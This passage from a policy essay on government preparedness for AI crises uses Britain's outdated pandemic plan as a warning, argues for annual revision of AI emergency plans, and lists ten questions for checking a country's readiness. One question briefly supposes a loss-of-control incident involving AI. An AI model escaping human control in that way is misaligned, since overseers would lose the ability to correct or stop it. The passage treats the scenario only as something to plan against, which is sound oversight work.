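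A fixed revision date might have prevented Britain from entering 2020 with a pandemic strategy from 2011. How often a plan needs revising depends on how fast the danger changes. The inquiry recommended a three-year cycle for pandemic exercises, but that is too slow for AI, because the length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling in well under a year. Annual revision is more realistic, with an earlier revision after a serious incident, a large jump in AI ability or a reorganisation that moves the people named in the plan.

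### Ten questions for an outsider

Britain's high ranking in 2019 shows that a country can look better prepared than it is, so an outsider should ask for names, dates and examples. Answers about failure and unfinished work are especially useful, because a government has little reason to invent them.

1. Which minister would lead the response to an AI crisis tonight, and who would take over if that minister could not be reached?
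2. When did officials last hold a national AI exercise, and did it cover a loss of control as well as a cyberattack?
3. Did AI developers and data centre staff take part, and did they have to hand over information or disconnect anything?
4. What went wrong in the exercise?
5. Who is responsible for correcting each fault, and how many are still uncorrected a year later?
6. Have the hospitals, local authorities and companies that would have to act received the lessons?
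7. Can reviewers outside the government examine the plan and publish criticism without a minister's permission?
8. What does the law require ministries and AI developers to prepare, and what happens if they do not?
9. How much money can officials spend only on this work, and what can the country do now that it could not do before?
10. When did officials last revise the plan, and what event would make them revise it early?
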